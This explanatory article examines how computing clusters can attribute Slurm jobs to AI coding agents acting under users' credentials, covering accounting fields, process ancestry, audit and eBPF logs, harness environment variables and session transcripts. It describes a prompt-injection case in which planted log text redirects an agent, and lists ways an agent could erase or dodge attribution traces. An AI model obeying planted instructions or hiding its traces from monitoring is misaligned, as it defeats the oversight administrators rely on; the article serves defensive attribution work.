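# Telling AI agents' cluster jobs from those of the people whose credentials they use

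## What does a cluster record when an agent submits a job?

A computing cluster is a group of networked machines that many people share for work too large for a single computer, such as simulating the climate or training a machine-learning model. Users connect to a login node, a shared machine where they edit files and submit jobs. A job is a script and a request for processors, memory, graphics cards (GPUs) and time. The scheduler, the software that queues jobs and assigns them to the cluster's machines, starts the script once those resources are available. Many research clusters use Slurm, a free scheduler that the company SchedMD maintains.

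Every job runs under somebody's name. A user proves an identity to the cluster with a credential, such as a password, key, ticket, token or certificate, and the cluster treats the user as a principal, which is an identity that a system can authenticate, give permissions to and name in its logs. On a research cluster, a principal is usually a person. SchedMD's *Accounting and Resource Limits* says a user name "should refer to the same person" on every machine that reports to one accounting database.

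Coding agents make that link between name and person less reliable. An agent is a language model run in a loop in which it issues commands, reads the results and decides what to do next. The program that runs this loop and executes the commands is the harness; Claude Code and Codex are examples. In *Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior*, a position paper on agent security in research computing, Li (2026) observes that an agent on a cluster commonly acts under its user's credentials and so inherits the user's access to files and to the scheduler. Li also notes that Aalto Scientific Computing in Finland already publishes guidance for people who run such tools on its Triton cluster. Shared credentials create a problem of attribution, which means establishing which person or piece of software performed a recorded action.

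### Maria's two jobs

Suppose Maria, a doctoral student, wants a better learning rate for an image classifier. She logs in to the cluster, starts a coding agent in her terminal on the login node, asks it to tune the model and goes to lunch. The agent reads her training code and writes a script, `tune.sh`, that tries eight learning rates. It submits the script as a batch job with Slurm's `sbatch` command. The last line of `tune.sh` calls `sbatch` again to submit `final.sh`, a long training run that uses the best of the eight rates. Maria typed neither `sbatch` command and has read neither script.

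People already run agents on clusters at a much larger scale than this. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) gave one agent a research question about image-recognition networks and access to a shared cluster's scheduler. Over about ten weeks, the agent submitted roughly 150 training jobs, which used about 2,400 GPU-hours. The longest job ran for around six days. The researchers wrote the brief, moved the project from phase to phase and repaired some failures. The agent chose each experiment, changed the code, submitted the job and decided whether to keep the result.

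### How the tuning job gets Maria's name

When Maria logs in, the login node starts a shell for her under her numeric user ID (UID), say 20417. Linux gives a new process the UID of the process that started it, unless a privileged program changes it. Maria's shell starts the harness, which therefore runs as 20417. When the model's output contains the command `sbatch tune.sh`, the harness starts another shell to execute it, and that shell starts `sbatch`. All of these processes have the same UID, which is normal Linux behavior and involves no stolen credentials.

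`sbatch` must now send the job to Slurm's controller, slurmctld, which usually runs on a different machine. The controller needs proof of the UID behind the request, since otherwise any program could claim to be any user. This proof usually comes from MUNGE, a small authentication service. SchedMD's *Quick Start Administrator Guide* instructs administrators to synchronise user and group IDs across the cluster and install the same secret MUNGE key on every node. `sbatch` gets a credential from the MUNGE service on the login node and sends it with the request, and the controller's side verifies it with the shared key. The credential typically expires after 300 seconds.

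Since version 23.11, Slurm has also had its own plugin for the same purpose. According to SchedMD's *Authentication Plugins*, both mechanisms let Slurm check that a request comes from a legitimate user ID and group ID on another host, using a key that the hosts share. With Slurm's own plugin, a login node runs a helper program, sackd, so that commands such as `sbatch` can authenticate. A site may also accept JSON Web Tokens, which are signed text tokens that carry a Slurm user name. An agent in Maria's session can use any of these methods that Maria can use.

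SchedMD's *Related Software* says that an authentication plugin identifies "the user originating a message". Strictly, the plugin identifies a numeric user ID (UID). MUNGE correctly establishes that a process with UID 20417 made the request. But processes started by Maria and by her agent both have that UID, and neither plugin checks which of them started the process.

`sbatch` exits once the controller has accepted the script and assigned a job ID, but the job may wait in the queue for minutes or days. The controller sends its accounting records to another program, SlurmDBD, which writes them to a MySQL or MariaDB database. If SlurmDBD is down, the controller stores the records and forwards them later, though it starts to drop messages if the backlog exceeds the maximum queue size. A site has to turn accounting on. According to SchedMD's *slurm.conf*, the manual for Slurm's main configuration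 file, the default setting keeps no accounting records.

### The accounting record

Administrators and users read the stored records with the `sacct` command. The values in the record below are invented, but SchedMD's *sacct* defines every field. "Account" means the budget to which Slurm charges the job, not Maria's login.

| Field | Value for the tuning job | Who or what supplies it | Could it hold the agent's name? |
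|---|---|---|---|
| JobID | 48213 | Slurm | No |
| User and UID | maria, 20417 | Slurm, from the authenticated ID | Only if the agent had its own login |
| Account | vision-lab | The submitter, or a default | Only if the site opened a budget for agents |
| JobName | tune.sh | The submitter; otherwise Slurm uses the script's name | Yes |
| SubmitLine | sbatch tune.sh | Slurm, which copies the full command | Only if the command contains it |
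| WorkDir | /home/maria/classifier | The directory in which `sbatch` ran, unless the submitter names another | Only through a folder's name |
| Submit | 2026-10-06T12:14:09 | Slurm | No |
| NodeList | gpu07 | Slurm | No |
| Comment | (empty) | The submitter | Yes, if the site stores comments |
| Extra | (empty) | The submitter | Yes, if the site stores this field |
| WCKey | (empty) | The submitter | Yes, if the site tracks these keys |
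| AdminComment | (empty) | An administrator | Yes |
| SystemComment | (empty) | Usually a Slurm plugin | Yes |

`sacct` can print around a hundred other fields, most of them measurements such as memory use, processor time and energy. None records the program that submitted the job or the machine the request came from. The lack of a field for the machine is a little surprising, because the controller, slurmctld, gets an IP address from the MUNGE credential at submission and looks up the matching host name. NodeList gives only the machines the job ran on.

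Several fields could hold an agent's name, and the easiest to use are those the submitter fills in. SchedMD's *sbatch* lists options for a job name, an arbitrary comment, an arbitrary extra string and a "workload characterization key" (WCKey), a label for grouping usage across budgets. Maria could tell her agent to add a comment with its own name to every job. The job name needs no special setting, but Slurm stores Comment and Extra in the accounting database only if an administrator has set the corresponding flags, and it ignores the WCKey unless the site has turned on tracking.

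All of these labels are self-reported, though. An agent may omit the comment because nobody told it to add one or because it forgot the instruction partway through a long session, and a person can add the same comment to a job typed by hand. A site can refuse jobs that use a WCKey the user has no access to, but an agent running as Maria has access to the same keys she does. The labels can also change after submission, since SchedMD lists Comment, Extra and WCKey among the job fields that the administration command `sacctmgr` can modify.

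AdminComment and SystemComment are better protected. Only an administrator, root or Slurm's own service user can set an AdminComment, and only a Slurm administrator can modify a SystemComment once a plugin has written it. Slurm always records both, so a centre could use either one to give agents' jobs a mark that users cannot edit. It would first need to identify those jobs, and the standard record provides no way to do that. A centre has more evidence if it stores each job's environment or logs process ancestry (the chain of parent processes that started a given process).

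That leaves the User field, the one Slurm authenticates, which holds only one principal. If the agent had its own login, the field could name the agent but would then omit Maria. Recording "this agent, acting for Maria" would require delegation, in which one principal acts for another under a credential that names both, and the standard record has no pair of fields to hold the two names.

The follow-up job is even harder to trace to the agent. `tune.sh` runs on a compute node under Maria's UID, and when its last line calls `sbatch`, the command authenticates as before, since the compute nodes also have the shared key. The database gains another record with the same User, UID and Account, a new JobID, and `final.sh` as the JobName, but the record has no field for a parent job. A submitter can use `sbatch` to make one job wait for another, but that dependency specifies only the order in which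 jobs run, not which job submitted the other, and `sacct` has no field for it. An investigator could notice that job 48213 was still running when the follow-up job entered the queue and that the two share a working directory, but both would also be true of a job that Maria submitted by hand from that directory while 48213 was running. The agent's session on the login node may also have ended hours before `final.sh` starts.

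### Three questions, one user name

When Maria types `sbatch` herself, a reader can tell from her name in the record who is accountable for the job, which software acted, and whether she asked for this action. When an agent submits the job with her credentials, her name alone is not enough to establish all three.

Maria's name is still at least a starting point for accountability, since the centre knows whose budget to charge and whom to email, whatever rules it has about agents. But the job record doesn't show which software called `sbatch`. The record is the same whether the call came from Maria's shell, a harness or a script on a compute node.

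Even when nothing goes wrong, whether Maria asked for a job is a matter of degree. She asked for a tuned model, which plausibly covers eight short trials but less clearly covers a long final run on the lab's budget. Li describes a worse case, which he calls a "hijacked authorized agent". A user asks an agent to diagnose a failed job in project A, and the job's log contains text that an attacker planted there. The agent treats the text as an instruction and reads files from project B, or launches an unrelated job. The user belongs to both projects, so the account is allowed to issue every command, and the system may record only permitted activity by that user. The paper reports no experiments or success rates for such attacks, so it doesn't show how often they happen. However often they do, Slurm's accounting has no field for what the user asked for, so no query can recover it.

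Knowing which software submitted the job would not establish what Maria wanted. Li points out that a log of everything an agent did shows which actions it selected, but not whether it took them for the user's task or because of hostile text. To show that, the agent or its harness would have to record the task and link later actions to it. Proof that Maria wanted the job would not identify the software either, since she might have typed the command herself.

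Shell scripts, timed tasks and workflow managers have submitted jobs under their owners' names for decades, and clusters have managed without a field for them. The record has never distinguished software from people, but one can infer less from it when the software is an agent. A person wrote or chose a script's logic in advance, so somebody who reads the script can usually see what that person meant to happen. An agent chooses each command after reading files, error messages and logs, some of which other people wrote, so it is less accurate to treat its actions as its owner's than it is with a script.

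So even a centre that holds Maria responsible in every case benefits from knowing which software acted, partly because this helps it reconstruct incidents. Suppose a job overwrites a shared dataset. If Maria submitted it by hand, the investigator can ask her, but if an agent did, the best evidence is the harness's transcript of the session, which contains the request, the files the model read and the commands it issued. An investigator who sees only `maria` in the database has no particular reason to look for a transcript, and Maria, who was at lunch, may sincerely say she knows nothing about the job.

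Applying rules to agents requires the same information. Safdar and Saadeldin forbade their agent to run training on the login node, have more than one job going at a time, or repeatedly ask the scheduler whether a job had finished. They added the ban on polling partway through, to fix a reliability problem. Such a ban also protects other users. SchedMD warns against calling `sbatch` or `sacct` in loops, because enough simultaneous requests can slow Slurm's central programs or even deny service to everyone. The two researchers wrote their rules into the agent's instructions, which works for people who run one agent and watch it. But a centre that wanted to limit every agent on the cluster, and not people, would have to recognise an agent's request when it arrived.

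The same gap makes it awkward to stop one agent. An administrator can cancel a runaway agent's jobs one by one, but the agent can submit more, so it is surer to block its submissions. Slurm can refuse any job that lacks a registered association, which is a combination of cluster, budget, user and optionally a partition (a named group of machines). But an agent that runs as Maria uses her associations, so removing them would block her own jobs too.

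A job can also run without any person having started it. `final.sh` may begin at two in the morning, when Maria is asleep and the agent's session has closed. The usage report lists it as one more training run by a student who trains models, charged to the right budget and submitted from her usual directory. The entry would look the same if the agent had misread her request or followed an instruction planted in a log, so nobody reading the report would have reason to ask her about it.

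## Which traces show that an agent submitted the job?

Slurm's accounting database does not record which program called `sbatch`, but other parts of a cluster hold evidence of it. Some of this evidence exists only on the machine running the command, and only while the command runs. The rest is attached to the job or stays in the agent's own files. How much a centre can recover depends on what it collects and how the agent reaches the scheduler.

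### On the machine that runs `sbatch`

Linux records the parent ID of every process. When Maria's agent submits `tune.sh` from the login node, a monitoring program can follow these IDs from `sbatch` back through its process ancestry: the shell that the harness opened, the harness, Maria's login shell and the SSH server she connected to. A known harness in that chain is good evidence that an agent issued the command. *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents* (Zheng, Marthen and colleagues, 2026) used this evidence to label activity on the login nodes of a Harvard cluster. Ancestry can also distinguish two agents that one person runs at the same time, because each has its own harness process.

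The chain doesn't last long, though. `sbatch` often exits in well under a second, and Linux then drops it from the process table. Zheng and colleagues took a full snapshot of each login node every five minutes and ran a lighter monitor that checked the process table five times a second. At that rate, the monitor has about a one-in-four chance of catching a command that lasts 50 milliseconds. They acknowledge that they missed short-lived processes, but argue that this resembles sampling in time and should not bias their results. That seems fair for estimating how active agents are overall, at least if agents' commands last about as long as people's. Sampling is much less useful for finding out whether an agent submitted a particular job.

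Checking for a harness when the job starts would not fix this. Safdar and Saadeldin had their agent end its turn after every submission so that it used no tokens while the job was queued or training. Submitting a job took seconds, but training could take days.

The chain can also fail to show whether an agent submitted the job. If a parent exits before its child, Linux gives the child a new parent, usually process 1, and the link to the harness disappears. The same happens when an agent runs a command through tmux, a program that keeps terminal sessions alive after logout, because tmux starts commands from its own server process. A monitor also needs a list of harness names, so it will miss homemade or renamed harnesses. An editor such as VS Code, connected remotely to the login node, may start both Maria's terminal and the agent's, so both have the same ancestors.

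Kernel tracing solves the sampling problem. With eBPF, an administrator can load small programs into the Linux kernel that run whenever a chosen event occurs. A tracer that runs whenever a new program starts can log every `sbatch`, however brief, with its parent, arguments, user ID and time. Zheng and colleagues note that eBPF could have gathered the same information more efficiently, but would have required kernel-level instrumentation on a production facility. Tracing can also lose events during a heavy burst, and it covers only the machines where it is installed.

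Linux's audit system is an older way to log the same events. An administrator adds a rule that records each `execve` call, with which a process starts a new program. With invented values, the entry for Maria's first job would include:

`ppid=31877 pid=31902 auid=20417 uid=20417 tty=(none) ses=412 comm="sbatch"`

The login service sets the login ID, `auid`, when Maria logs in. Linux assigns the session number, `ses`, at the same time, and every process passes both on to its children. Both stay the same if she switches to another account with `sudo`, and an ordinary process cannot change its login ID once it has one. The login ID is therefore good evidence of whose login a process came from, but it doesn't distinguish Maria from her agent, which inherits it. The session number can help tell them apart if Maria ran the agent in one login and worked by hand in another, because the two logins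 have different numbers. An investigator can also rebuild a process's ancestry from the `ppid` values, provided the log covers processes that copy themselves without starting a new program.

The `tty` field names the terminal attached to the process, but it is weak evidence by itself. People usually type commands into a terminal, while a harness may detach its commands from the terminal or let them inherit the one where Maria started the harness. Timed tasks, background scripts and single commands sent over SSH often have no terminal either.

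Someone must still match the log entry to a job. The accounting record contains no process ID, so they have to use the user, submission time and submit line, which become ambiguous if an agent sends several identical commands in one second. While a job is queued or running, `scontrol show job` also prints the submitting machine and the ID of the process session that made the request. Grunewald's question to the Slurm mailing list, *Find out submit host of past job?*, notes that the submitting host seems to be lost when the job finishes. A centre can save it before then by recording the command's output. In the SchedMD support ticket *Store Job Scripts in Slurm Database* (2019), Kilian Cavalotti describes how his site recorded the full output through a program that the controller runs before each job, because `sacct` left out details the site needed.

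### What travels with the job

A process also passes environment variables, which are named pieces of text, to its children. Many harnesses add their own variable so that other programs can detect an agent. The table below combines three 2026 versions of a detection library, docs.rs' *is-ai-agent 0.5.0*, docs.rs' *is-ai-agent 0.4.0* and docs.rs' *is-ai-agent 0.2.0*. Its entries are the library developer's findings, not promises from the companies that make the harnesses.

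| Harness | Variables in the commands it runs |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | `CLAUDECODE`, `CLAUDE_CODE_ENTRYPOINT`, `CLAUDE_CODE_SESSION_ID`, `AI_AGENT` |
| Codex | `CODEX_SANDBOX`, `CODEX_CI`, `CODEX_THREAD_ID` |
| Cursor | `CURSOR_AGENT` |
| Gemini CLI | `GEMINI_CLI` |
| GitHub Copilot's agent mode in VS Code | `AI_AGENT` |
| goose | `AGENT` |

Some harnesses set no identifying variable. Vercel's *detect agent* promotes `AI_AGENT` as a universal variable and others have proposed `AGENT`, but when introducing the library, the developer sdairs wrote that agents have no standard way to identify themselves yet. The variable names also change, so a centre that searches for them would have to keep its own list up to date. Between versions 0.2.0 and 0.4.0, the library dropped one Claude Code variable from its list and added three.

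An environment variable can also suggest that an agent submitted a job when a person did. Version 0.2.0 attributes `CURSOR_TRACE_ID` to the Cursor editor and `CURSOR_AGENT` to Cursor's command-line agent, but *CodingAgentDetector.cs*, from Microsoft's developer tool Aspire, treats either variable as a sign of an agent. If the editor sets `CURSOR_TRACE_ID` in every terminal it opens, the Aspire code would classify a person typing there as an agent.

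These variables are useful on a cluster because, according to SchedMD, `sbatch` copies the caller's whole environment into the job by default, so `tune.sh` starts on the compute node with `CLAUDECODE` still set. The options `--export=NONE` and `--export=NIL` drop everything except variables that belong to Slurm and its plugins. Careful users use these options to make jobs more reproducible, so a missing variable is not a sign that somebody hid an agent.

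Slurm's copy of the job's environment disappears with the job unless an administrator has added `job_env` to the accounting settings. With that setting, Slurm stores the environment of each batch job, and SchedMD documents `sacct -j 48213 --env-vars` as the way to read it. Some harnesses include a session ID in the environment, which an investigator can use to trace a job number to one particular conversation. Socket's *agent cli detector*, another detection library, lists Claude Code, Codex and Cursor among the harnesses that expose a session ID, and Gemini CLI, Cline and OpenCode among those that don't.

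Storing environments takes up a lot of space, however. In *enabling job script archival*, Edmon (2023) advised another administrator to store job scripts but not environments, which he said "add too much storage for little gain". He added that Slurm had no way to prune stored scripts or environments, so his own site had to blank the whole column of environments in the database. Edmon also explained that Slurm hashes every script and environment and stores identical copies only once. This works well for scripts, which many jobs share, but less well for environments. Agents would probably increase the storage needed, since every new session ID makes another environment unique. Environments may also contain passwords and API keys, which a centre may not want in its accounting database.

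A lighter option is a job-submit plugin, site-written code that the controller runs on each request. It could look for a short list of harness variables and copy only those into AdminComment, which users cannot edit. The comment would be no more reliable than the variables.

The submit line and the batch script are easier to keep. SchedMD told a customer in 2021 that Slurm stores the submit line from version 21.08 on, and that the `job_script` setting makes it store the script too. Slurm keeps the script as submitted, so later edits to `tune.sh` don't change the stored copy, but it doesn't store any other programs the script calls, such as Maria's training code. More importantly, neither the submit line nor the script records who wrote it. `sbatch tune.sh` is the same command whoever types it, and a script written by an agent looks the same in the database as one Maria copied from a colleague.

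### The harness's session log

The harness's transcript is usually the most informative trace, because it connects a plain-language request to a Slurm job more directly than any other trace does. It includes Maria's request and the agent's commands, and it can show which prompts she approved. When `sbatch` succeeds, it prints the new job's number, and the harness returns that output to the model, so the transcript normally includes the line "Submitted batch job 48213".

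Zheng and colleagues explain why little else can replace it. A conventional workflow system runs steps that are defined in advance, so it can record how each result was produced. An agent changes its plan as it goes and works through the ordinary shell and scheduler, which have no natural point for recording its reasons. Someone reviewing the project later may be unable to tell the run behind a published result from the abandoned variants.

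The centre doesn't control an agent's transcripts. Claude Code and Codex have kept theirs in hidden folders in the user's home directory. The user can delete them, and the harness may do so automatically after some weeks. If the harness ran on a laptop, the transcripts are stored there. A centre that wants transcripts for investigations would have to ask for them promptly or require users to keep them.

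### Which traces a user's processes can change

An agent that runs as Maria can do anything her other processes can. It can unset a variable, detach a command from its parent, start a harness under another name, create a terminal that no person is using, or edit its own transcript. If the centre has set permissions properly, only administrators and system services can write to the audit log, the output of an eBPF tracer and Slurm's database, so the agent cannot rewrite them.

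Protected storage only prevents changes to a value after it arrives. Slurm's stored environment accurately copies what `sbatch` sent, but Maria's processes set the contents before submission. The parent ID and login ID in an audit entry are stronger evidence, because the kernel supplies them and the user's process cannot simply replace them. But a process can detach from the harness before it calls `sbatch`, and the log will then correctly record an ancestry that does not include the harness.

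The presence of a trace is stronger evidence than its absence. Few people would have reason to set `CLAUDECODE` by hand before submitting their own job, but a job without it may come from a person, an unlisted harness, a scheduled task or an agent that used `--export=NONE`.

### Six routes to the scheduler

The table shows where each trace remains if the centre collects it on the right machine. "Yes" means the trace connects the submission to the agent.

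| Trace | Agent on the login node | Agent on a laptop, over SSH | Agent inside a running job | Job that submits another job | Timer or workflow manager | Agent using a remote service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process ancestry | Yes | No, it stops at the SSH server | Yes, on the compute node | No, it stops at Slurm | Timer: no. Manager: yes, if the agent started it and is still running | No, it stops at the service's program on the cluster |
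| Audit login ID and session | User's login only | User's login only | Usually blank | Usually blank | Timer: user's ID, new session. Manager: login that started it | Login that started the service's program, if any |
| Terminal | Varies | Usually none | Varies | None | Usually none | Usually none |
| Harness variable | Yes | No, unless SSH forwards it | Yes | Yes, by default | Timer: no. Manager: yes, if the agent started it | No |
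| Submit line and script | Text without an author | Text without an author | Text without an author | Text without an author | Text without an author | Text that the service generated |
| eBPF log | Yes | The SSH command only | Yes, on the compute node | The first job, but not the agent | Timer: no. Manager: yes, if the agent started it | The service's program only |
| Harness's session log | Yes | Yes, on the laptop | Yes, if the job saves it | The first job only | The set-up only | Yes, on the agent's machine |

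Agents already work inside jobs. *HPCAgent-Bench* (2026), a framework for testing agents that optimise code, submits one Slurm job for each experimental set-up. The job starts a model server, the agents and a program that evaluates their work. If such an agent submits another job, its harness will be among the ancestor processes of `sbatch`, but it will be running on a compute node, so a centre that monitors only its login nodes will miss it.

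When an agent schedules a submission, the traces it leaves depend on the timing method. `sbatch --begin` sends the script to the controller at once and only delays its start, so the agent leaves the same traces as with any other submission. If the agent instead adds a line to Maria's crontab, cron, the standard Linux timer, calls `sbatch` later, with a minimal environment and no connection to the harness. A workflow manager that submits jobs as their inputs become ready inherits the agent's environment variables, but remains the agent's descendant process only while the harness runs.

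*ASCEND* (Liu, Herath and Petersen, 2026) describes a system in which Claude Code or Codex runs on the researcher's own computer. The researcher logs in to the cluster once, with a password and a two-factor confirmation. This opens an SSH connection that stays available for eight hours in the example configuration, and every later command reuses it without another login. In the four cases the paper reports, no part of the agent ran on the cluster. ASCEND includes a submission tool that checks requests against site rules and could have marked jobs as the agent's, but the agent could bypass it, and all four cases used ordinary scheduler commands.

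If Maria worked this way, the cluster would record an `sbatch` process that descends from the SSH server. `CLAUDECODE` would normally stay on her laptop, because SSH passes on only the variables that both machines' settings allow. The audit session number would no longer distinguish her from the agent, because under the configuration in Liu and colleagues' paper, a terminal window she opens by hand can share the agent's connection and therefore its session number. The terminal field would be more useful here than on the login node, since her window would have a terminal and the agent's single commands usually would not. A script Maria had written to send commands over SSH would still look like the agent. On one of the paper's two clusters, the connection leads to a compute node that Slurm has allocated, where login-node monitoring records nothing.

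*Diamond Agent* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a service that sits between an agent and several supercomputers. The agent runs on the user's machine and asks the service to carry out a task. The service chooses a machine and queue by fixed rules, then submits the job through Globus Compute, which runs work on remote systems through user-authorised programs called endpoints. Three of the four supercomputers in the tests had an endpoint on a login node. On the cluster, the job can therefore be traced back only as far as the endpoint.

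The service keeps much better records than the cluster does. It stores the objective, the reasons for each placement, every attempt, the scheduler's job IDs and an append-only stream of events. A centre could trace a job to its task if it had access to these records, which are outside its own systems. They would not always prove that an agent made the request, because ordinary programs can call the same operations.

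Sometimes neither a person nor a model chose to submit a particular job. The service can retry a failed job, extend its time limit or move a waiting one without calling the model. In one test, Xie and colleagues placed four tasks on four supercomputers. Three finished while the fourth was still queued at Anvil, so the service moved it to another machine, Vista, where it completed. The agent had requested the task but had not chosen to submit it to Vista.

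### Where Maria's second job loses the agent

A centre that keeps an audit or eBPF log on the login node can trace Maria's first job back to the agent's harness. The log links the harness to `sbatch tune.sh`, the time and submit line link that command to job 48213, and the transcript contains the same job number.

When job 48213 starts, Slurm's service on gpu07 launches `tune.sh`, so no process the script starts has the harness as an ancestor. When the script's last line runs `sbatch final.sh`, the ancestry goes from `sbatch` to `tune.sh` to Slurm. The audit login ID is usually blank because Slurm's service started when the machine booted, not from a user's login. The agent's transcript doesn't contain the new job's number unless the agent later looked it up.

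Three traces can still link the second job to the agent. By default, `CLAUDECODE` and the session ID pass from the login node into `tune.sh`, and from there into `final.sh`. If the centre stores scripts, job 48213's record includes a copy of `tune.sh`, which ends with `sbatch final.sh`. The transcript shows the agent writing that line. An investigator could get from the second job to Maria's conversation using the stored environment alone.

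The environment is also the easiest of these to lose. If `tune.sh` called `sbatch --export=NONE final.sh`, the investigator would first have to work out that `final.sh` came from job 48213. An eBPF tracer on gpu07 could show this, since Slurm commonly places a job's processes in a control group whose name includes the job ID. Without a tracer, `tune.sh` could include its own job ID in the second job's name when it calls `sbatch`, so that the accounting record would identify the first job.

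A long chain causes the opposite problem. Some scripts resubmit themselves for weeks to get around time limits, and each new job would inherit the variable from a session that ended long ago. The variable would correctly show that an agent started the chain, but not whether an agent was still making decisions or whether Maria had since rewritten the script.

### Jobs with more than one author

Even with complete traces, a job may not have a single author. Suppose the harness asks Maria before it runs `sbatch tune.sh`, and she presses Enter. The agent wrote the command and the harness ran it, but Maria authorised it, possibly without reading the script. Or suppose the agent only writes `tune.sh`, and Maria submits it herself the next morning. Her own shell then calls `sbatch` from her terminal, with no harness variable set, even though the agent wrote the whole script.

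Liu and colleagues had this difficulty in their own study. They planted a fault in a GPU job, which failed 2 minutes and 47 seconds after it began. The repair changed one line, and the resubmitted job started 29 seconds after the log recorded the failure. They kept both programs, the change, the job logs and the submission scripts, but not the agent's transcript. They report that the agent made the repair without human intervention, but concede that no one can confirm or refute this from the surviving files. In all four of their cases, an author set the goal and approved the resource requests while the agent wrote code and submitted jobs, so even with a transcript, one would have to define what counts as the agent's job.

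A yes-or-no label therefore needs a stated rule. Four plausible rules give different answers for Maria's jobs:

| What happened | A harness is an ancestor of `sbatch` | The job has a harness variable | An agent wrote the script | Nobody approved the submission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent writes and submits `tune.sh` without asking | Agent | Agent | Agent | Agent |
| Maria approves the agent's `sbatch tune.sh` | Agent | Agent | Agent | Not agent |
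| Maria submits the agent's `tune.sh` herself | Not agent | Not agent | Agent | Not agent |
| The agent submits Maria's own script without asking | Agent | Agent | Not agent | Agent |
| `tune.sh` submits `final.sh` while Maria is at lunch | Not agent | Agent | Agent | Agent |

The right rule depends on why the centre wants the label. Process ancestry suits a limit on how fast agents may send requests to the scheduler, because that limit applies to the program making the request. When investigating a faulty result, it is more useful to know who wrote the script. If the centre is worried about unattended spending, it needs to know whether a person approved the job, and of these traces only the harness's transcript is likely to show that.

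A centre has to publish its rule with any count of "agent jobs", because two centres with identical workloads could report very different shares under different rules. It also has to say how it treats jobs with missing evidence. Zheng and colleagues exclude processes that have neither a harness nor an interactive shell above them, whereas a centre that counted every unmarked job as a person's would attribute `final.sh` to Maria.

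A centre could instead keep separate entries for who requested a job, who wrote its script, who approved it and which program submitted it. Diamond Agent does this for one part of a job, the resource request, which may come from the user or from an AI draft. If it comes from a draft, the service stores the source, the model's rationale and a confidence value.

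## How much cluster work do agents do, and does their behaviour identify them?

Zheng and colleagues used process ancestry to estimate how much of the load on a working cluster at Harvard's FAS Research Computing group (FASRC) comes from agents. The cluster has more than 1,740 compute nodes, 122,000 processor cores and 2,000 GPUs. From 7 July to 1 August 2026, 1,611 users submitted 7,088,836 jobs, which used 35.7 million CPU-hours and 724,120 GPU-hours.

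### The Harvard count

The researchers collected Slurm's records of jobs and node allocations for the whole cluster, along with measurements of GPU use. On the login nodes, they combined their five-minute snapshots with the faster monitor, which concentrated on processes that came from a terminal or a known harness. They labelled a process agent-driven if it descended from a known harness, and human-driven if it descended from an interactive terminal shell with no harness above it. They excluded all other processes. Their results were:

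| Measure | Agents' share |
|---|---|
| Observed users | 19.5% |
| Submitted jobs | 55.8% |
| CPU core-hours | 29.1% |
| GPU-hours | 42.7% |

Agents' share of jobs was almost twice their share of CPU time. If both shares cover the same jobs, the average agent job used about a third as much CPU time as the average human job. Claude Code had the largest share of agent users and agent jobs, and an even larger share of agents' CPU time. GPU-hours were spread more evenly among the agent products.

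Zheng and colleagues use these shares to argue that computing centres should treat agents as principals in their own right, so it matters what the 55.8% measures.

### What the 55.8% counts

Zheng and colleagues attribute the 55.8% to "users running coding agents" in their abstract, but to agents in the body of the paper. The difference could be large. Suppose Maria asks an agent to fix a plotting script on 8 July and then submits 500 jobs by hand over the next three weeks. Those jobs came from a user who runs a coding agent, but no agent submitted them.

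Separating these cases requires matching each Slurm job to the process that submitted it, and Zheng and colleagues don't say how they did this. They could have matched `sbatch` commands to jobs by user and time, but their monitor would have missed many brief `sbatch` commands, leaving many jobs unlabelled. Or they could have counted every job from a user seen running a harness as an agent's. This would label far more jobs, but it would include all 500 of Maria's. They compare how quickly agents and people resubmit jobs, which suggests that they labelled individual submissions, but they also write about "agent-driven users", which suggests that they labelled people.

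This choice can matter a great deal when one user submits a large share of the jobs. According to *IN2P3 Computing Center 2024 Workload Dataset* (2026), 945 users submitted about 44.7 million jobs in 2024 to this French centre for nuclear and particle physics, and a single user submitted 27.9% of them. If that user had opened a coding agent once, labelling by user would have assigned more than a quarter of the centre's jobs to agents.

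It is also unclear what Zheng and colleagues count as one job. Slurm users can submit a job array, a single request that produces many similar jobs. In a figure caption, Zheng and colleagues explain that "submissions" counts each array once, while "jobs" counts every task in it. But they describe the 55.8% as a share of "job submissions" in one place and of "submitted jobs" in another.

Zheng and colleagues' figures for the cluster's test partition suggest that their percentages don't all use the same total. They report that agents sent 1.07% of their jobs to that partition and people sent 0.29% of theirs, and that agents are 2.285 times overrepresented there relative to their rate on the whole cluster. If agents submit 55.8% of all jobs, the two partition rates imply a factor of only about 1.5. A factor of 2.285 would require agents to submit about 23% of jobs. Perhaps agents make 55.8%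 of the requests but only about 23% of the jobs once arrays are expanded, or perhaps the cluster-wide rate includes unlabelled jobs. The paper doesn't contain enough detail to tell.

Agents also don't make a separate decision for each job. If agents submitted 55.8% of all 7.09 million jobs on behalf of 19.5% of all 1,611 users, each of those users would average nearly 500 agent jobs a day. In the study, an agent took a median of 16.3 minutes to submit a job, check on it, edit something and submit again. At that pace, one agent working around the clock would complete about 90 cycles a day, so most of the jobs would have to come from arrays, loops, scripts or several agents working at once.

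The estimate could also be too low, because the rule detects only agents whose harness runs on a login node. For clusters with shared login nodes, the ASCEND installer from Liu and colleagues recommends running the agent on the researcher's own computer. The Harvard rule would exclude most commands such an agent sends over SSH. If the agent kept a terminal open over SSH, the rule would count the agent as a person.

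The study is good evidence that agents are common on this cluster and that the people who run them account for a large share of its jobs, but much weaker evidence that agents themselves submitted most of those jobs.

### How agents and people behaved

Zheng and colleagues found large differences between the activity they labelled as agents' and the activity they labelled as people's:

| Behaviour | Agents | People |
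|---|---|---|
| Median commands per minute | 3.53 | 0.17 |
| Jobs cancelled | 10.3% | 2.3% |
| Jobs finished within one minute | 32.7% | 9.3% |
| Jobs finished within five minutes | 55.9% | 53.9% |
| Median job duration | 193 seconds | 278 seconds |
| Scheduler queries per submitted job | 3.18 | 1.87 |
| Median time to check, edit and resubmit | 16.3 minutes | 30.1 minutes |
| Same memory request after a job ran out of memory | 3% | 40% |
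| `head` calls per 100 submissions | 176.2 | 4.4 |
| `sed` calls per 100 submissions | 79.7 | 0.81 |
| `vim` and similar editors, calls per 100 submissions | 0.02 | 3.5 |

Many of these differences follow from how agents work. A person edits a file interactively in `vim`, whereas an agent usually changes it with a single command such as `sed`. A model can only take in a limited amount of text at once, so an agent reads a long file in pieces with `head` or `tail`. The high cancellation rate seems to come from trial and error. Agents often cancelled a running job soon after inspecting its output, and they submitted a new job after most cancellations.

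Some of the numbers are harder to interpret. The median rate for people, one command every six minutes, may include long periods when a terminal was open but nobody was typing. Zheng and colleagues don't say what period they used to calculate either rate. Their editor counts also leave out people who edit files in VS Code, or who edit on a laptop and copy the files to the cluster.

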